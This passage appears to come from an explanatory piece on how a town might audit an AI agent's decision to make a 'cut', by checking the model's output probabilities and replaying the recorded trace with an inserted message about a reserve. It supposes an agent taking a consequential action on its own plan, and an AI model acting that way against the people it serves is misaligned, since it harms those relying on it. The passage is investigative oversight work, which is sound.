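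The random choice of words can also produce an act the model did not favour. Shkolnikov therefore recommends looking at the model's scores for the possible outputs as well as the output itself. If the agent gave the cut a probability of only 2% just before making it, the command is poor evidence of a preference for cutting. The command would be better evidence if the trace had already committed the agent to the cut, because that commitment would be part of the model's input when it acted.

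The town can get closer to the original night by replaying the recorded trace. For a standard model whose parameters have not changed, the text processed so far determines its internal state, so the town can return the agent to the moment before the command and then insert a message that the reserve has just started by itself. If the agent usually abandons the cut from that point, the plan in that trace depended on the reserve. But the message also changes the model's state, so this tests a very similar agent a moment later and does not directly record what the original agent intended.
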